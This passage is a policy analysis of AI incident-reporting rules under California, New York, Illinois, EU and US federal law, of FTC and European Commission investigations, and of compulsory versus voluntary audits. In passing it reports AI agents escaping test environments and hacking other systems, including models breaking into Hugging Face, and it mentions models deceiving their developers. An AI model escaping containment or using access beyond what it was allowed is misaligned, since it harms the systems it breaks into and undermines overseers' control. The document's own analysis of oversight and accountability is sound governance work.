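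California's SB 53 probably didn't require a report of this incident. The law covers "critical safety incidents", which are events such as a theft of weights or a loss of control that injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A company must report these to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymized yearly summary. Anthropic told the State Department within about two weeks, so it would probably have met the 15-day limit had the law applied.

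Neither New York's law nor Illinois's was in force at the time. Under New York's 72-hour rule, a company that discovered an incident as late as September 30 would have to report it by October 3, five days before Anthropic contacted the State Department. But the rule covers only critical incidents, and twenty unprocessed forms would be unlikely to qualify. From 2028, an Illinois auditor could at least ask why a company took until September to notice something its model had done in May.

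*European Union.* The forms did no serious harm, so they probably weren't a "serious incident" under the AI Act either. For worse cases, the code of practice sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office. A company has two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The public has no general right to see these reports.

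*US federal government.* No statute set a deadline, but within hours the task force declared that AI companies "must immediately disclose" incidents and that this was "not optional". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The duty was the broadest of all, since it covered incidents of any size and, in Anthropic's case, included telling the public. It was also the weakest in law, because the statement named no penalty.

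The state definitions may miss much more serious events. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so SB 53 might not have required a report unless the models had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. This example supports the Carnegie study's concern that California may not hear enough about serious incidents. Europe's code deals with cybersecurity breaches more directly.

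Better definitions may take a long time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one developer's plan for a federal law, notes that Congress passed a reporting law for critical infrastructure in 2022 and that the incidents it covers still have no settled definition.

After the visa case, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA also published voluntary practices for handling incidents. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the administration had by then embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. A month later, on November 12, the task force instead recommended that agencies ease liability to encourage disclosure, according to *White House Urges Easing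 Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software vendor Emergent, gives the proposed period as 12 months.

Companies might report more incidents, especially near misses, if reporting protected them from penalties. But if a company gets protection simply for reporting an incident, it has less reason to prevent the next one. Officials could protect the report itself while still penalizing false statements, long delays and repeated failures. The public won't benefit from more reports unless someone publishes at least a summary.

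### Investigations so far

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone furthest toward forcing companies to hand over evidence, even without an AI law. In October, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

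The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It could compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with the company's internal records, which outsiders usually can't do. A subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing, though, and the public may see little of the evidence unless the agency brings a case. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that wants agencies to go easier on companies that disclose incidents. It isn't clear how the agency will reconcile that leniency with enforcement.

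The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters on December 4. The Commission had already asked both companies how they test and contain their models, after their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research. If they are right, the Commission could examine a released model in detail but might have no authority over the tests in which several of 2026's worst known incidents occurred.

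### Should audits be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory audits argue that a company with something to hide won't volunteer for a serious one. The Transparency Coalition compares AI audits with financial ones, which investors rely on because companies can't opt out. A legal duty would also apply to every competitor, so a careful company wouldn't fall behind a careless one. OpenAI's support for part of the FRONTIER Act suggests that at least one leading developer can accept a mandate, although a large company may also welcome rules that it can meet more easily than its competitors can.

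Cost, which opponents worry about, is a weak objection to audits for the companies that the state laws cover. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimated, a basic audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue about 0.1% of that revenue. Desai, whose firm sells audits, warns that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers. The objection would therefore become stronger if lawmakers lowered the threshold or customers began to demand audits from everyone.

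The fear that rules will entrench large companies is better supported. Smaller and open-source developers told Fortune that a few dominant firms were shaping federal policy in private. An audit standard written by the accord's six signatories might require tools and teams that only they have. Publishing the rules in draft and letting smaller companies comment on them would help.

Leaks are also a danger, as METR's two near misses show. But working on site reduces the risk, which is the same whether the audit is compulsory or voluntary.

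Another objection is that nobody knows how to do outside assessments well enough yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) agrees that they can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise, but calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. That is a reason for a law to start with what auditors already know how to check, such as access lists, incident logs and whether a filter is running.

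Critics fear that voluntary audits will make companies look more accountable than they are. Under the accord, a company could hire a friendly firm, give it a narrow task, keep the report private and still truthfully say that it has an independent auditor. Lawmakers might then see less need to require audits. But voluntary audits can also make a later mandate easier to carry out, by training auditors and revealing which methods work. The six companies could make that more likely by publishing each auditor's name, fee and scope, along with an auditor-approved summary of the findings.
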